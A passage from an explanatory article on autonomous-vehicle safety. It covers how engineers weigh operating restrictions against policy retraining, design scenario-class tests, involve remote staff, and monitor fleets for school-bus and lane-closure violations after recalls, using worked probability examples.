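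Engineers can separate these causes with the replay tests described earlier. If the car still enters the work zone when the software is given the correct label, better recognition alone will not fix the problem. If the January car stays behind the bus after a correct reply from the remote agent, engineers should look at the agent's screen, training and time pressure before they retrain the policy. They could also require a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus.

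### Restricting operation or changing the policy

The expected harm per week from a scenario class is

harm = n × q × h

where n is the number of encounters, q is the probability that the car fails in one, and h is the average harm from a failure. A restriction lowers n, while a learned fix lowers q. A restriction can work at once because it does not depend on the policy behaving any better.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet meets 200 freeway lane closures a week and wrongly enters 2% of them, or four a week. Barring the cars from freeways cuts wrong entries to zero immediately. If the fleet instead avoids only closures that road agencies announce in advance, and those make up 80% of the total, it still meets 40 a week and wrongly enters an average of 0.8 a week.

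Now suppose engineers lift the restriction and retrain the policy. On closures that resemble the training examples, the failure rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. On the rest it stays at 2%. If 70% of closures resemble the examples, the fleet enters about 1.5 a week:

140 × 0.002 + 60 × 0.02 = 1.48

An engineer who tested the policy only on familiar closures would expect 0.4 entries a week, when the true rate is almost four times that. The policy may have learned to respond specifically to orange cones, and a closure marked by patrol cars has none.

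Restrictions reduce service for passengers, and trips that move from freeways to surface streets bring different risks. The fleet also stops collecting examples of the hazard, so engineers have to use test drivers, closed courses or simulation to develop and check the fix.

Control over the cars matters too. Waymo owns every vehicle in these recalls, knows which software each one runs, and installed the school bus fix on all 3,067 in 12 days. Tesla's supervised system runs mostly on cars that customers own. A supervising driver can brake before a Tesla breaks the law, so some software mistakes may never lead to a report. Tesla would have to count both takeovers and violations in each scenario class. It can restrict its software remotely, but the owner can still drive the car into the same work zone by hand.

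### Testing a fix across the whole class

A class should be defined by the dangerous behaviour, so that it includes causes engineers have not found yet. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers cars that passed a school bus while it was preparing to load or unload, while it was loading or unloading, as it finished, or at any time with its arm out. This definition includes failures caused by the faulty priority, a missed light pattern or the remote agent's wrong answer. A test of the "blocking the bus" problem alone would cover only the faulty priority.

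Real incidents suggest which variations to test. The Atlanta car approached from a side street, while the Austin car in January was travelling towards the bus on a road with five lanes. Other drivers passed the bus before the remote agent replied. An engineer might combine five approach directions, four light patterns, three levels of daylight and traffic that either stops or doesn't:

5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations

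Running each combination three times takes 360 simulations and will reveal any that always fails. A combination that fails 10% of the time has only a 27% chance of failing at least once in three runs, so the riskiest combinations need many more runs. Engineers should keep some combinations and locations out of the training data. They should also run the software from before the fix on the same tests, because if that version passes, the tests do not reproduce the problem.

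Some tests should include remote staff. Engineers can mix recorded scenes with known answers into the staff's ordinary requests and measure how often the staff answer incorrectly. Engineers can also give the car a wrong answer in simulation and check whether it still has enough evidence to refuse to pass the bus.

The same tests need to run again before every release, even if an update seems unrelated to school buses. Suppose an update raises the failure rate in this class from almost zero to 1%. A test with 300 independent encounters has a 95% chance of detecting at least one failure. If the rate rises only to 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%. At 2,000 encounters a week, a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean an average of two illegal passes a week, so monitoring is also needed to detect failures that the tests miss.

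Installing a fix gradually lets a company compare updated and older cars on the same days, but the comparison may take longer than the company expects. Suppose each half of the fleet meets 1,000 school buses a week and the old software passes one in 1,000 illegally. Over 12 days, the older cars would make about 1.7 illegal passes on average. Even if the fix did nothing, the updated cars would have an 18% chance of making none, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the fix worked.

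After the rollout, engineers should review recordings of every stopped bus the cars meet, or a random sample, without waiting for a citation. Video from the buses' own cameras offers an independent check. If those cameras record ten violations and the company's monitoring found only six of them, it is probably missing about 40% of the violations that the cameras can detect. This count can serve as one of UL 4600's safety performance indicators.

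Engineers should also decide in advance how many failures will bring back a restriction. With a limit of two closed-lane incidents in a month, Waymo would have stopped freeway driving before the three incidents on 9 November. The limit should apply to the whole class of incidents, so that a new kind of closure doesn't reset the count.
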